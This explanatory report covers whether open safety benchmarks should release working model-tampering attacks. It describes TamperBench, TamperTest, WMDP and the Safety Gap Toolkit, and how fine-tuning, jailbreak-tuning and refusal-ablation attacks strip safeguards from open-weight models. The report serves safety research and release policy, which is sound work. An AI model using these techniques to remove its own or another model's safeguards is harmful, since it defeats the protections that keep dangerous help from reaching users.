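# Releasing working model-tampering attacks in open safety benchmarks

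## What tampering attacks are and what a benchmark releases

A tampering attack changes a language model's weights or internal activations to weaken its safeguards. Safety researchers run these attacks to learn how long a downloadable model's safeguards last when someone tries to remove them. Some also build benchmarks, which are shared sets of attacks, test questions and scoring rules that let different teams compare results. A benchmark like this is hard to use unless its maintainers publish working attacks. But anyone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can use the same code, and maintainers can't recall it once it has been downloaded. So before release, they have to decide which parts to publish, to whom, and how much harm they are prepared to make possible.

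### Open weights and trained refusal

A model's weights are the numbers that turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, places these models towards the open end of a scale that runs from fully closed models through chat applications and paid programming interfaces. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer withholds the training code and data. Release is permanent because deleting the hosted copy stops many casual users but not anyone who already has the file.

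These models can be highly capable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

A model gets its abilities from training on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it useful for doing harm. Developers then train it further on examples of good conduct, including refusals of dangerous requests. This further training produces trained refusal, which Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, likened to putting a smiley face on a model whose harmful abilities are still there underneath. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point similarly distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its guardrails, which determine how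 much of that help a user gets.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add more protection, such as input and output filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable filters that come with an open-weight model. That leaves only the protection the developer trained into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train them further with standard, public tools.

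Some developers try to keep a model ignorant of hazardous subjects instead of training it to refuse requests about them. They filter hazardous material out of the training text, or they apply "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. Filtering seems to work better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is about ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences that developers add afterwards, though a filtered model can still use hazardous text that a user supplies.

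### Two families of attack

A model's output is *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the prompt and *θ* is the weights. To compute it, the model produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, *h*. A tampering attack changes *θ* or *h* directly, whereas an ordinary jailbreak changes only the prompt, searching for an *x* that the model won't refuse.

A fine-tuning attack changes *θ* by training the model further on pairs of requests and replies, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that makes those replies more probable. An attacker uses this procedure to make compliance more probable, just as the developer used it to make refusals more probable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that training on ordinary, harmless data sets has also eroded safeguards unintentionally. Casper and colleagues hold that enough training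 on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If so, a defender can only hope to increase the amount of training and data an attacker needs.

A steering attack changes a model's activations while it runs, without further training. The activations at a given point in the model form a vector, a list of numbers that also describes a direction in a high-dimensional space. Some directions are associated with recognisable behaviours, such as refusal. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can read these vectors and add to them or remove a direction from them. Other changes, such as deleting some of the weights to make a model smaller, can also weaken safeguards, but most attacks in tampering benchmarks use further training or steering.

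### Why testers alter the model

If an unmodified model refuses ten thousand dangerous requests, the tester has learned only how it responds to those prompts. The model's worst behaviour is a maximum over every possible input *x*, so testing some inputs gives only a lower bound on that maximum. With open weights, an attacker can also change the weights *θ*, which the prompt test doesn't cover.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argued on these grounds that tampering belongs in model evaluation. They borrowed a rule from engineering, that a building must withstand loads well beyond those of normal use. They applied eight unlearning methods to one open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved eight versions of the model from each method. One more model from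 earlier work brought the total to 65. They ran eleven attacks on these models, five that only changed the input and six that tampered with the model itself, and scored the models on a multiple-choice biology test before and after.

The original model got 70% of the questions right. After unlearning with Erasure of Language Memory, one of the better methods, it got 24%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. A tester who used only prompt attacks would have wrongly reported that the model had lost most of its dangerous knowledge.

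The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK institute then contributed its own prompt attack, which it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The unlearning methods that left the model useful failed within 16 steps of training. That is hardly enough to teach a model biology from scratch, so the knowledge was presumably still in the model after unlearning.

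Che and colleagues also concluded that even testers of closed models should use fine-tuning attacks, as a deliberately pessimistic estimate of what some future jailbreak might achieve. The evidence for this is thinner. Their models all descend from a single, rather small one, and when they repeated the work on models with refusal training, they had only nine, too few to show whether the results of tampering attacks reliably predict those of prompt attacks. The case for testing open-weight models this way doesn't depend on that prediction, because tampering is itself the threat.

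One method in the experiment, Tamper Attack Resistance, did resist tampering. The best attack raised the biology score only from 28% to 36%. But the model had also lost much of its ability to write, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test where the original scored 0.78. A model that struggles to write a fluent sentence is not useful, even if it is safe, so tamper resistance means how well a safeguard survives tampering *while the model stays useful*. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with nine tampering attacks in public code, likewise counts an attack as successful only if the safeguards weaken and the model's general abilities largely survive.

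Few developers report tests like these. Casper and colleagues went through the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found tampering tests for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and checked 37 families released up to April 2026. They found that one family met all four and most met none.

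The people who invent defences test them too leniently. Their papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. This gap is probably the best reason to publish working attacks. If every team writes its own, readers can't tell from the score whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

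### What each artifact saves an attacker

"Releasing the benchmark" sounds like one act, but a tampering study consists of several artifacts, and a maintainer can release each of them separately.

| Artifact | What it holds | What it saves an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method and the measured results | Guesswork about which approach works |
| Attack code | A working program that alters a model | Programming, and much of the skill it takes |
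| Harmful training data | Dangerous requests with compliant replies | Collecting or writing examples |
| Tuned settings | The training choices that worked best on a given model | Trial runs |
| Test questions | The requests or exam questions behind the score | Thinking up what to ask; more if an answer key holds hazardous facts |
| Model answers | What the altered model wrote | The attack itself, where an answer is correct and dangerous |
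| Altered weights | A finished model with its safeguards stripped | Everything but the download and a machine to run it on |

How much these savings matter depends on who is attacking. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers: ordinary users, who never modify weights; skilled developers with a single machine and public tools; professional teams; and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. A professional team can write its own attack code, so publication saves it some time. An ordinary user may not get far even with the code in hand. What the ordinary user can do is download a stripped model that someone higher up has already made, and this is why altered weights sit at the bottom of the table. There is no shortage of them. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their makers had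 tuned specifically to lack safeguards. (Not all altered weights are of this kind. The 64 models that Che and colleagues released are ones in which they had *suppressed* dangerous knowledge, for others to study.)

Tse and colleagues report that attackers can get a model with its safeguards intact to generate harmful training data instead of collecting it themselves, which weakens the case for withholding such data. Casper and colleagues are less sure, and say it is unclear how much the need for data slows attackers down.

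Tuned attack settings may deserve more attention than they get. Hossain and colleagues ran a 40-trial search for every pairing of attack and model, and anyone who receives the winning settings can skip that search. This saves a modest amount of money. Casper and colleagues suggest that even an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, so 40 trials would cost hundreds or low thousands. The settings are worth more than that to someone who wouldn't know how to run the search.

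When a benchmark includes both questions and model answers, releasing the answers is usually the greater worry. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) releases 1,554 test prompts, all from datasets that were already public, but no model responses in runnable form. Similarly, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes keeping raw answers in a restricted store that logs each visitor and giving everyone else statistics and redacted excerpts.

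### The choices at release

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) called for procedures to decide when and how to release different types of machine-learning output, and warned that no single rule would fit all of them. Maintainers now mostly choose among four release options.

Under full release, everything a user needs to repeat the attack is public. Under partial release, the maintainer publishes some artifacts and withholds others, as with the prompt bank. Under gated release, people apply for access and the maintainer checks them before sharing anything. Under results-only release, the maintainer runs the attack privately and publishes only the findings. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is an example of results-only release from OpenAI, where the researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they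 could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

Maintainers can set different levels of access for different artifacts. *DACE* (2026), a paper on training models against attacks that evolve along with them, describes keeping the attacker model's weights private, making a cleaned-up archive of attacks public, and sharing the full archive with people who sign an agreement not to misuse it. An agreement alone is a weaker safeguard than vetting the people who sign it.

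Security researchers would add coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells whoever can fix it before publishing. This works poorly for open-weight models because copies that people have already downloaded keep the flaw even after the developer releases a corrected version.

All of these choices run in one direction. A maintainer can publish next year what stayed private this year, and cannot do the reverse.

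### Added risk and the harm ceiling

Added risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what public tools and knowledge already allow. It equals E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release], and people tend to forget the second term. The literature mostly calls this marginal risk. The US telecommunications agency NTIA used the idea in its 2024 report on open model weights, with closed models and other existing technologies as the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a closely related quantity, "harmful capability uplift", as the increase in one user's ability to do harm beyond what conventional tools already give. Added risk also depends on the number of users, so an artifact that helps many users a little can add more risk than one that helps a few experts a lot.

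A standard way to estimate marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specify the threat, analyse the risk that exists without the release, analyse the existing defences, present evidence of the marginal risk, ask how hard that extra risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. The second step matters most for a tampering benchmark. If people can already download copies of a model with its safeguards removed, code that removes them from the same model adds little risk, but code that is the first to break a new defence may add a good deal.

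*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges that the framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risk and does not count what is lost by *not* releasing. Each release also becomes part of what is "already public" when the next one is assessed, so a series of releases can each look harmless while the total risk grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up for model releases, and the same reasoning applies to attack code.

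A harm ceiling is a written limit, set before release, on the harm a benchmark's artifacts may add. This is a working term, since the field has no settled name for such a limit. Tse and colleagues use "risk thresholds" for the boundaries of unacceptable risk in releasing a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares ways of deploying a model against an "acceptable-harm range" and finds that, for the most advanced models of June 2026, only internal use clearly fell within it. Those limits apply to models, whereas a harm ceiling applies to the code, data, settings and weights that come out of testing one. For instance, a harm ceiling might rule out releasing anything that lets a person with no training experience strip a model that has no public stripped copy yet.

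## TamperBench: nine tampering attacks in public code

The TamperBench team released its attacks in full, so anyone can download and run them. Saad Hossain led the project in Sirisha Rambhatla's machine-learning lab at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The main partner was FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group in Berkeley, and researchers from Toronto, ETH Zürich and MIT also took part. The team posted the paper in February 2026 and an extended version in June, then presented the work that August at KDD, a large data-mining conference.

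Hossain and colleagues built the benchmark because nobody could compare the existing defences, which left anyone choosing one for a new model with very little evidence. They checked which of six common tests, three of safety and three of usefulness, the inventors of four well-known defences had used. No two had used the same safety test, and only two had a usefulness test in common. Outside testers had also overturned some published claims of resistance to tampering.

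### What the repository contains

All nine attacks follow earlier published work. Two imitate accidents by training the model on harmless text. One of these changes all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Three more train the model on openly harmful examples, one by changing all the weights, one with LoRA, and one in a second language. Another three use jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests that already contain a jailbreak, so that it learns to comply when that jailbreak is used. The ninth, the embedding attack, is a steering attack.

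In an earlier version of the paper, the team did jailbreak-tuning by hiding a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, as an attacker must do to get past a company that checks its customers' training data. By June they had stopped hiding the harmful examples, since nobody checks what people train a downloaded model on.

The repository also includes tests for safety and general ability, and seven defences that the team re-implemented so that users can harden a model themselves. One script takes a model and a list of attacks, then tampers with the model and scores it.

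The script can also search for the best attack settings. It tries one group of settings, scores the altered model, and uses the result to choose the next group. Hossain and colleagues gave each pairing of attack and model 40 trials, except for the embedding attack, which takes too much compute to repeat that often. Eight attacks on 21 models at 40 trials each comes to 6,720 trials, far more than the inventor of a defence would usually run to test it.

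Outsiders can add their own attacks. A contributor writes the attack to a common template, and the search and scoring work on it automatically. They can keep the attack in their own repository or submit it to the main one.

### The StrongREJECT score

TamperBench measures harm mainly with StrongREJECT, a test that Alexandra Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024. The tester puts a fixed set of harmful requests to the model, and a grader, itself a language model, judges each answer. The grader decides whether the model refused (*r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise), then rates how specific the answer is (*s*) and how convincing (*c*), each from 1 to 5. The score for one answer is

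(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

so a refusal scores 0, and a fully specific, fully convincing answer scores 1. The model's score is the average over all the requests.

In an earlier version of the paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 15% of requests after the malicious attacks, and its answers averaged 4.58 for specificity and 4.64 for convincingness. With these figures, the formula gives 0.85 × 7.22 / 8, or about 0.77, which is the score Hossain and colleagues reported.

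The score is better than a simple count of refusals, because a model that agrees to help and then rambles gets a low score. But the grader doesn't check whether the answer would work. Specific, convincing instructions can score close to 1 even if they are wrong, so 0.77 does not mean that 77% of the answers were dangerous.

Scores also depend on the grader. In the earlier version, the team graded the same kind of attack results twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and once with a small model trained for the job. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.77 with both. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 0.74 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.57 with the small model. Qwen therefore looks about as fragile as Llama when GPT-4o-mini does the grading, but considerably tougher when the small model does. Since changing the grader can shift a score this much, differences of a few hundredths between models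 probably mean nothing.

In the June version, Hossain and colleagues also compared changes in StrongREJECT scores with changes in scores on three other safety tests. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, which is decent agreement but not enough to make the tests interchangeable.

### Why the benchmark caps lost ability

An attacker who cares only about the StrongREJECT score can train a model until it complies with every request but is useless. In the earlier version of the paper, a Llama model defended with ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusal during training, scored about 40% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question. Hossain and colleagues then chose the full fine-tuning attack that raised the harm score most, with no limit on how much ability the model could lose, and the model's exam score fell to 0%.

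To rule out results like that, the team set a cap. If *S*(*k*) is the harm score after an attack with settings *k*, *U*(*k*) is the exam score after it, and *U*₀ is the exam score before, the benchmark reports the largest *S*(*k*) among trials where

*U*(*k*) ≥ 0.9 × *U*₀

A trial therefore still counts if the model's score falls from 44% to about 40%. If the score falls any lower, the trial is excluded, however compliant the model has become. Raising the cap to 20% led to higher harm scores, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen models.

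The cap also makes the test fair to a particular kind of defence. Self-degraded defence, one of the methods in the repository, is designed so that harmful training also damages the model's general abilities. The attacker gets a compliant model that can't do much. Without a cap, this would look like a successful attack.

The cap has limits. It uses only one exam, MMLU-Pro, although when that score fell by at least 10%, four other ability tests also fell that much in 79% to 89% of cases. The June version uses 560 questions, up from 140. For a model scoring near 44%, the sampling error on 560 questions is about two percentage points, or about half of the four points the cap allows. The cap also counts only the ability lost to the attack. If a defence has already ruined the model, the attacker starts from a low *U*₀ and the cap doesn't count that earlier loss.

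Tamper Attack Resistance, the defence that left Che and colleagues' model barely able to write, did the same kind of damage here. In the earlier version, it lowered the worst harm score by 0.21, but the defended model scored 16% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against 44% for the original. Part of the loss came from answers that weren't in the required format, but when a language model graded the answers for meaning instead, the score rose only to 24%.

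### What the attacks did

All 21 models failed, with at least one attack on each producing a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying under the cap. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe attack.

In the earlier version, harmful training with LoRA did at least as well as training all the weights on 14 of the 21 models, and it needs less computing power. The embedding attack looked mild against models with 7 to 8 billion weights, but it was run without a search, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Training on harmless text also tended to raise the harm score, which should worry companies that adapt open-weight models for ordinary purposes.

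The smallest models seemed to resist tampering better. The smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.69 after the malicious attacks, against 0.83 for the largest in the main test. Hossain and colleagues found that it refused about as rarely as the larger model, but its harmful answers were lower in quality.

TamperBench also tested whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes it harder to tamper with. This training seemed to make Qwen3 slightly more resistant, but it made Llama 3 less resistant. In the earlier version, the Llama assistants refused about as often as the raw models after tampering but wrote better harmful answers, presumably because their training had made them good at following instructions.

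None of the 21 models has more than about 8 billion parameters, so they are far from the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Several are raw models that had never had a developer's full safety training, and five are versions of a single Llama model with different defences added. In the earlier version, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65 before anyone tampered with it, so there wasn't much of a safeguard to remove. The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026), nonetheless presents all 21 as leading models whose built-in safeguards the team defeated.

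Hossain and colleagues have begun to test larger models, with early runs at 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, but the broad comparison across attacks is still limited to small models. Developers of large models have no comparable evidence that size protects their models.

### What happened to the defences

For the five defended Llama models in the main comparison, the team used weights published by the defences' inventors, which avoids any argument about whether the team had applied the defences properly. The team also tested the seven defences it had re-implemented, and none withstood the attacks at full strength.

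Re-implementing a defence can introduce errors, and the team's checks against the original papers gave mixed results. Its copy of T-Vaccine did better than the inventors had reported. Its copy of Tamper Attack Resistance lowered the harm score only from 0.760 to 0.717 across five attacks. Self-degraded defence had little effect with the original settings. After the team changed one setting, the results resembled the published ones but did not match them exactly. Inventors who think the team got their defence wrong can read the published code and correct it, which they could not do with only the scores.

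The repository can tune a defence as it tunes an attack, by searching over settings, in this case for those that leave the lowest harm score after tampering. This tuning helped when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack. The result is modest, but later defence research could build on it. If defences can only make tampering harder, every defence will look worthless in a test that uses one overwhelming attack.

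When the paper first appeared in February, Hossain and colleagues called Triplet a leading defence. In their abstract for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they described it as often the most robust. By June they had removed this claim from the abstract and concluded that current defences largely fail.

The earlier figures already gave reason to doubt Triplet. It lowered the average score across malicious attacks by 0.25, a large improvement, but lowered the worst score by just 0.01, so it would do little against an attacker who tries them all. The stronger form of jailbreak-tuning in the June version may also have hurt Triplet's results, though the team changed other things as well.

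### The decision to release everything

As of 27 May 2026, the README on the front page of TamperBench's repository had instructions for installing the code, running a search against a named model and adding new attacks. It had no warning about misuse and no explanation of why Hossain and colleagues had chosen full release. The June version of the paper also has no ethics or misuse statement in its main text or appendices.

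Neither the README nor the paper gives the reasoning behind the release, but the team may have assessed the risk of misuse without publishing the assessment. The README links to a licence and a contributing guide, either of which could set conditions. The Creative Commons licence on the paper covers the paper's text, not the code. Maintainers can also add a policy to the repository at any time.

In the University of Waterloo announcement, Rambhatla warned that people could use a capable model without guardrails to do harm "at scale", and Hossain doubted that any present defence can keep a public model safe. Rambhatla also defended open-weight models as essential to research and accountability. The team hoped that other researchers would refine the tool. Nobody in the announcement discussed whether someone might use the tool itself to remove a model's guardrails. FAR.AI, however, had explained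 in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* why it was releasing similar code, the Safety Gap Toolkit.

TamperBench gives an attacker the attack code, with ready-made configurations for some attacks. The README lists no stripped models for download, but each fine-tuning attack saves the altered model when it finishes, so whoever runs one ends up with a stripped model.

The automatic search is probably the most useful part, because testers and attackers both want the settings that make a model as harmful as possible while keeping it capable. The cap makes the benchmark more accurate, but it also makes the winning settings more useful to someone with bad intentions. The search is also inexpensive. In the earlier version, Hossain and colleagues put a 40-trial search at roughly three hours on an A100, a data-centre processor that rents for a few dollars an hour. That is much cheaper than 40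 runs of a longer attack would be, because the models are small and the training is short.

However, the attacks were already in the literature, and people can carry out most of them with standard training tools. The code also adds little where a copy of the model without its safeguards is already online. It most helps a developer who has some model-training experience and one machine but is unwilling to read nine papers.

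The argument that the attacks are already public gets weaker as the repository grows. The code will run on future models, so nobody has to wait for an expert to adapt the attacks when a developer releases a new one. An outsider may also contribute the first attack to break some defence. Hossain and colleagues explain in detail what code a contributor has to write, but they don't explain in the paper how they would decide whether to accept such an attack, or whether they would warn the defence's inventors before publishing it. Even a careful assessment of the original nine attacks would not answer these questions.

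### TamperTest, a smaller public release

Isabel Dahlgren of ETH Zürich and Aashiq Muhamed of Carnegie Mellon University made much the same choice on a smaller scale in *TamperTest* (2026), publishing code for four fine-tuning attacks. They built it on Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and tried it on eleven models. Other researchers can add models, tests and attacks.

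Their attacker wants to recover hazardous biological knowledge that a developer has removed, where TamperBench's wants to stop the model refusing. They also test the model repeatedly during the attack, because a safeguard that lasts 400 training steps is better than one that fails at step 50, even if both models end up in the same state. At each step *t* they multiply two numbers:

resistance(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

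Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets *wrong*, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this curve over the whole attack. A model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time, so a defence can't earn a high score by destroying the model's capability.

Tamper Attack Resistance therefore came last of the eleven. Latent adversarial training, the best of the three defences that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, scored 0.321, barely ahead of an undefended Llama at 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that gap is too small to show that the defence works.

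A model that answers the same share *p* of questions correctly on both kinds of test has a resistance of *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25. A model can exceed 0.25 only if it scores lower on hazardous biology than on the other test, whether or not anyone gave it a safeguard. The top score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which had no added tampering defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made training data may explain the score.

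TamperTest is probably the less useful of the two downloads for an attacker. Its main comparison runs each attack with fixed settings, so the code measures how well a model resists that attack, and users have to find a stronger attack themselves.

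## WMDP and the Safety Gap Toolkit: releases that hold back hazardous content

Some teams publish a benchmark but withhold its most dangerous parts. WMDP, released in March 2024, is a public test of weapons-related knowledge that leaves out the questions its makers found most worrying. The Safety Gap Toolkit, which FAR.AI released in July 2025, strips a model's safeguards and uses WMDP to help measure what the model can then do. FAR.AI published two working attacks and a long list of dangerous questions, but not the answers to those questions.

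### An exam built from safer questions

By early 2024, governments and leading AI companies were designing tests of whether models could help people build weapons, but they kept the details private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that these tests covered only a few routes to harm and that the secrecy hindered outside research. People who wanted to erase hazardous knowledge from a model had no shared way to check whether they had succeeded.

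The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI brought together academics and consultants to write the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test that cost more than $200,000. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024).

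Questions about how to build a weapon would teach people to build one, so Li and colleagues avoided them. They sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is ordinary textbook material, red is knowledge that someone could use directly to cause mass harm, and yellow lies between them. All the published questions are yellow. Li and colleagues looked for yellow topics that come before a red one, sit next to it, or form one part of it. For example, a cyberweapon combines several components, and the exam asks about components separately. They also favoured knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, so that a developer who erased it from a model would do less damage to defensive work.

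The idea is that a question can reveal what a model knows without teaching the reader much. Someone who can name fifty chess openings probably plays well, but reading a list of the names won't help anyone win a game. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

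### How the team screened the questions

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team dropped flagged questions immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists reviewed each question in those subjects for sensitive content. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess the whole publication against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information as well as goods.

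Li and colleagues also left out whole areas of dual-use biology that they said cannot appear in a public benchmark, and they said they chose topics unlikely to add significant risk. They still acknowledged that the exam might "inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and cited their screening as the protection against that. Readers can learn what experts worry about from a list of topics, even if every answer is harmless.

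During screening, the team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. They used it to check the benchmark's central assumption, that yellow questions can stand in for more hazardous ones. They ran two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on the public and private questions before and after unlearning. Both times, each model scored about the same on the two sets. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement, presents this as the evidence that unlearning the public material also removes the excluded material.

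The result is good support for the proxy, but with 122 questions the sampling error is about four percentage points, so the test could miss a modest difference. The private questions also share the public ones' writing process and format. Results on them can therefore support using the exam to predict answers to more sensitive exam questions, but not to predict whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

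Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B got 65.5% of the public biology questions right and Yi-34B got 76.3%. Withholding the private questions kept a collection of sensitive facts out of public view. But if the two models did about as well on those questions as on the public ones, most of the facts were already in weights that anyone could download in early 2024.

### The restricted training texts

WMDP also comes with texts for unlearning. A "forget set" contains the material a developer wants the model to lose, and a "retain set" contains ordinary material it should keep. For biology, the forget set is the research papers the experts used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub.

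The biology forget set is the part of the release that the team restricted. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped make the exam, set up a request form where applicants give their name, institution and collaborators, and academics also name their lead researcher. Applicants agree not to share the texts outside their list of collaborators without permission. SecureBio tells them on the form to email if the data hasn't arrived within 24 hours, which leaves little time for a thorough check.

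The current access rules are less clear. The Center's Hugging Face collection, *WMDP Benchmark*, lists a biology forget set of about 24,500 entries, updated in May 2025, but doesn't show whether visitors must apply for access. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* reports that no chemistry forget set was publicly released. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities, so the lack of a release may not have been a security decision.

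A collection of already published papers can be worth restricting, because choosing them took expert judgement and the collection saves a reader that work. A forget set is also dual-use, because training on the texts a developer uses to remove knowledge from a model can also restore that knowledge.

An early version of Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, while its score on a broad general exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method also erased a good deal of harmless virology. They then tried an automated prompt attack on Yi-34B, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The attack succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. However, when they trained an unlearned Mistral-7B on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity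 score recovered. They concluded that anyone with downloadable weights could "trivially" restore the knowledge, and recommended unlearning mainly for models that companies run themselves.

Researchers still use both the exam and the texts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method with them. But the exam dates from 2024 and has become less useful for measuring the most capable models. A speaker describing SecureBio's work in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* called many biology tests "pretty much saturated", meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

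Some newer tests get closer to practical skill, and their makers control access more tightly. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on solving laboratory problems, many of them with images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much biomedical detail models reveal under pressure, has two tiers. Its makers plan to make the first public, with the scoring rules, the analysis code, the overall results and versions of the scenarios that have placeholders for operational details. They plan to restrict access to the second, which holds the more detailed material.

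### What the Safety Gap Toolkit measures

WMDP measures a model's knowledge but not whether it complies with dangerous requests, so a model can score well and still refuse all of them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure both knowledge and compliance, before and after removing a model's safeguards. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski had also worked on WMDP.

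The ideal test would put realistic, high-risk requests to a model and compare its replies with answers written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and thought that publishing one could itself be a serious security risk. They used two safer measurements and multiplied them:

*E* = *A* × *C*

*A* is accuracy, the share of WMDP questions the model gets right. *C* is compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests it answers instead of refusing. They call the product *E* the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the increase in *E* when someone removes the safeguards:

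gap = *E*(after) − *E*(before)

For each exam question, the toolkit records whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, instead of using its written reply. Refusals therefore don't lower *A*, because even a model that would refuse still gives an answer. For *C*, the team made 1,111 open-ended questions about weapons and cyberattacks: 283 on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cybersecurity. The StrongREJECT grader checks whether each reply complies.

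It isn't entirely clear how the team made these questions. According to the paper, a language model wrote them from a list of topics and a safety classifier removed the ones it classified as safe. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the team chose WMDP biology questions that the classifier flagged as dangerous and rephrased them as open questions. The difference affects the measure because *A* and *C* are about the same facts if the dangerous questions are rephrased exam questions. If they aren't, a model might be accurate on the exam material but inaccurate on the dangerous material, and the product would overstate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues list this possibility as a limitation.

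### What happened to Llama

The toolkit removes safeguards with a fine-tuning attack, which includes an automatic search for good settings. It also offers refusal ablation, an earlier steering attack by Arditi and colleagues that edits the weights to remove the refusal direction. The main case study covers Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Dombrowski and colleagues report that accuracy in biology rises from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and that removing the safeguards hardly changes it. They also report that compliance is typically below 5% in the original models and up to 95% in the altered ones.

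A fine-tuning attack with a small set of harmful examples left the largest model's accuracy at 0.85 but raised its compliance rate from 0.03 to 0.80. *E* rose from about 0.03 (0.85 × 0.03) to 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80), so the gap is about 0.65. All of it comes from compliance, because the model's measured knowledge of biology did not change.

The table gives the same calculation for every Llama model, using the biology figures in the paper.

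| Model | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, after fine-tuning | *E*, after fine-tuning | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
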